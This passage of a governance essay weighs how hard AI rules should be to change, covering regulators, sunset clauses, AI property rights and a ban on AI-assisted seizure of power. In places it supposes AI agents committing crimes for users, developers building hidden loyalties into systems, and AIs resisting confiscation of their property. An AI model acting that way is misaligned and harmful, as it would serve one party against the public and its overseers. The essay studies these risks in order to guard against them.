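Her principle about penalties suggests one weakness in Anthropic's old pledge to pause, which relied on the company to impose a severe penalty on itself with little outside pressure. A regulator could instead start by ordering more tests, then restrict who may use a model, and stop its release only if those steps failed. Her principle about monitors suggests that an auditor whom a company can hire and dismiss is a poor substitute for one who answers to the public.

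Törbel's freedom to govern itself is a worse model for AI. A villager who overgrazed the meadow harmed his neighbours, who could see how many cows he grazed. AI companies can harm people who live far away and cannot inspect what the companies do, so an agreement among the companies would leave out most of the people it affected.

### Tools for making rules last or end

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary law. A constitution may require a large majority, a referendum or a long delay for an amendment, or forbid a change altogether. Entrenchment also makes mistakes and injustices last longer. The US Constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808 and barred any amendment to that clause until then. Too much rigidity can also lead a country to replace its constitution instead of amending it. Bolivia's 1828 constitution forbade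 all amendments until 1838, but the country adopted a new constitution in 1831.

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, which applies Jefferson's idea to one law at a time. The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons lapsed in 2004 without a vote to repeal it, because Congress did not renew it. Peel's income tax of 1842 was supposed to last three years, but Parliament has renewed it ever since. A sunset clause favors whoever gains if the legislature fails to act. It therefore suits emergency powers, which a government would have to justify again. It suits a restriction on AI companies much less well, since the companies would only have to delay one vote for the restriction to end.

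Scheduled review requires legislators to reconsider a law while it stays in force. Fourteen American states ask voters every ten to twenty years whether to hold a constitutional convention, and voters usually decline. Review avoids the gap between laws that Madison warned about, but it takes time, gives lobbyists a regular opening and can become a formality.

Legislators can also set a goal and delegate the technical standards to experts. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can change that number without a new Act. Delegation keeps the details current, but many of the experts work for the companies being regulated. It also makes the law depend on the standards being ready on time, and the EU's were late.

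Having two bodies do the same job protects against one of them failing. Suppose each of two inspectorates misses 20% of dangerous models. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%. If they run the same tests on information from the same company, the figure could be close to 20%. Duplication also increases false alarms. If each inspectorate wrongly flags 5% of safe models, almost 10% will face a delay. Companies may also look for the more lenient of two regulators, as the American mortgage lender Countrywide did when it changed supervisors in 2007, the year before it had to sell itself to a bank.

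### Old institutions or new ones

A legislature that wants to regulate AI can give the job to an existing regulator or create a new one. An existing regulator has legal powers, a budget and staff who know how to take a company to court. Businesses already expect to obey it, which is Hodgson's test of whether a rule is real. But its procedures may be slow, and it may treat AI as a version of whatever it already regulates. A new body can hire specialists and write procedures for models that change every few months. But it starts with few defenders, so a change of government could end it.

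A legislature can also put a new unit inside an older department. The American and British safety institutes began inside older departments and survived a change of government, but lost some of their aims. A statute that set out such a unit's duties and let it publish its findings without permission would give it more protection.

An older department may also have reasons to soften the unit's findings. The US board that investigates transport accidents began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, whose own agencies it sometimes had to criticise. Congress made it fully independent in 1975. An AI testing unit could likewise start with an established department's staff and authority, then separate once it had its own reputation. It should probably separate sooner if the department's job includes promoting AI.

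A new court for AI cases might understand the technology better than ordinary courts do, but the government of the day would appoint all its judges at once. The SyRI and Robodebt cases suggest that ordinary courts can restrain automated government, and technical advisers could help their judges without replacing them.

### What each side would build

People who fear gradual disempowerment want to keep humans necessary, or at least influential. A law could reserve certain jobs, such as judge, juror and army officer, for people. But if a machine could do the job for a tenth of the cost, only the law would make people necessary, and a government could repeal it. Votes, widely held shares and the right to see how officials use AI would give people influence without requiring them to do the work. But these protections are only as secure as the institutions that enforce them, so human army officers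 who can refuse an order may be worth their extra cost even when other human workers are not.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues, proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse to break certain important laws, even when the user orders them to. The law would give these agents duties without necessarily giving them rights. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about "AI henchmen", agents so loyal to their users that they would commit crimes for them. The danger is greatest in government, where such agents could replace officials and soldiers who might have refused. The proposal depends on reliable training methods, which do not yet exist. It also offers little protection against someone who controls the legislature and can make an abuse legal.

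Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs property and contract rights could still work if training had given an AI the wrong goals, a case in which training it to follow the law would have failed. But rights are difficult to withdraw. If AIs owned a large share of the economy and a government then took their property, they would have the reason to fight that the rights were meant to remove. A legislature could start with limited rights, such as enforceable promises to individual systems, and learn from those before letting AIs own land or companies.

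Writers such as Bullock and colleagues want governments to have enough skill and computing power to keep up with companies. Almost every other proposal depends on this, because a ministry that can't test a model can't tell whether the model follows the law. But better tools also make an abusive government more dangerous, so courts and legislatures would need experts and AI systems that the executive does not control.

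MacAskill and others who worry about lock-in would delay choices that nobody could reverse, such as handing control of an army to AI or having AI enforce a constitution permanently. Delay does little harm if the decision can wait, but it puts a country at a serious disadvantage if a rival goes ahead. Countries would therefore need some way to verify that the others were also waiting, and the agreement to wait would itself have to last.

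These proposals disagree more about later steps than about first ones. Testing models, training officials and teaching AI to refuse illegal orders are useful under nearly all of them. The sharpest disagreement is over whether AIs should own property. Salib and Goldstein see this as a safeguard, while someone who accepts the argument of Kulveit and colleagues would see it as a further loss of human influence.

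### Deciding what to fix and what to leave open

The same procedure can help with very different rules. A designer divides the rule into parts and decides how hard each part should be to change. A part should be hard to change if its wrongful removal would be difficult to undo, and easy to change if it rests on facts that soon go out of date. The designer also considers whether people could recover if the part stayed in force when it should have been removed. The people who would gain from weakening a part should not control the decision to change it.

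| | Capability threshold | Ban on AI-assisted seizure of power | Income guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to change | Duty to test models and hold back dangerous ones | The ban, including for the government | The right to a minimum payment, and its funding |
| Who may change it | The legislature, by statute | Two-thirds of two successive legislatures, then a referendum | A majority in two successive legislatures |
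| Easy to change | Tests, passing scores, computing cut-off | Inspection methods, list of systems covered | Tax rates, extra payments, delivery |
| Who may change it | A technical regulator | Inspectors who answer to the legislature and courts | The legislature, in its yearly budget |

Suppose a law requires developers to test any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to withhold it if it could, for example, carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, after four years a model just under the cut-off will be as capable as one that needed 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations when the law passed. The number and the tests will therefore need frequent revision, but the duty to withhold a dangerous model will not, and removing that duty could allow irreversible harm.

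Developers would gain from a weaker threshold, so they should advise the regulator on it but not set it. The regulator could tighten the rules immediately, but would have to publish its reasons and wait ninety days before loosening them. This would tend to make the rules stricter over time, whether or not the risks grew, so an emergency tightening should end after six months unless the regulator confirms it with evidence. The duty to test models before release should be in a statute rather than the constitution, because such testing may turn out to be the wrong way to control them. The statute should have a review every three years and no expiry date.

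A ban on AI-assisted seizure of power would forbid anyone to use AI to cancel an election, ignore a final court ruling or unlawfully take command of the armed forces. It would also forbid developers to build hidden loyalties into AI systems. A successful coup might be impossible to undo, and the people most likely to want the ban weakened include presidents, generals and the heads of AI companies, so none of them should be able to suspend it, even in an emergency. A sunset clause would be a serious mistake, since a plotter could wait for the ban to lapse.

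A ban on military AI helping a leader carry out a coup should be hard to amend, despite evidence that easily amended constitutions last longer, because its purpose is to stop the leader rather than preserve a document. The ban should protect procedures without specifying who deserves to win, and it should not give AI soldiers a detailed definition of a fair election, which could go out of date. Human courts should settle disputed cases, and military AI should help neither side until they rule. This default could favour the side with more human soldiers, so it would make a coup harder but not impossible.

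The ban should also exist in more than one place. A constitution can state it, procurement law can require it in every military system, and developers can train models to follow it. At least two inspectorates should use different methods to look for hidden loyalties. A written ban would also make soldiers and officials more likely to refuse illegal orders together, because they would all know in advance which orders are illegal.

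An **income guarantee** needs less protection than the ban on seizing power, because people can recover from a payment that is somewhat too small or too large. It needs more protection than an ordinary budget item, because recipients who no longer worked would have little bargaining power. The law should set both a formula and a source of money that does not need an annual vote, to avoid what happened to Alaska's dividend and the American grant for poor families.

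In the earlier example, national income rose from 1,000 to 2,000 as AI spread. A guarantee that started at 100 and was adjusted only for prices would fall from 10% of national income to 5%. If the law fixed it at 10% of national income, it would rise to 200, but a slump that reduced income to 1,500 would cut it to 150. The law could promise the larger of 10% of national income and the original 100 adjusted for prices. The legislature could still pay more and choose which taxes to use.

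Jefferson would object that this binds later generations to pay. Requiring majorities in two successive legislatures to cut the guarantee partly answers him, because voters could still cut it if they wanted to after an election, but a government facing one bad year could not. Until then, money promised to the guarantee could not go to hospitals or schools. A legislature could reduce that cost by starting the guarantee at 1% or 2% of national income and writing into the law that it rises as labour's share of income falls. Voters would then not have to win the increase after losing much of their bargaining power.
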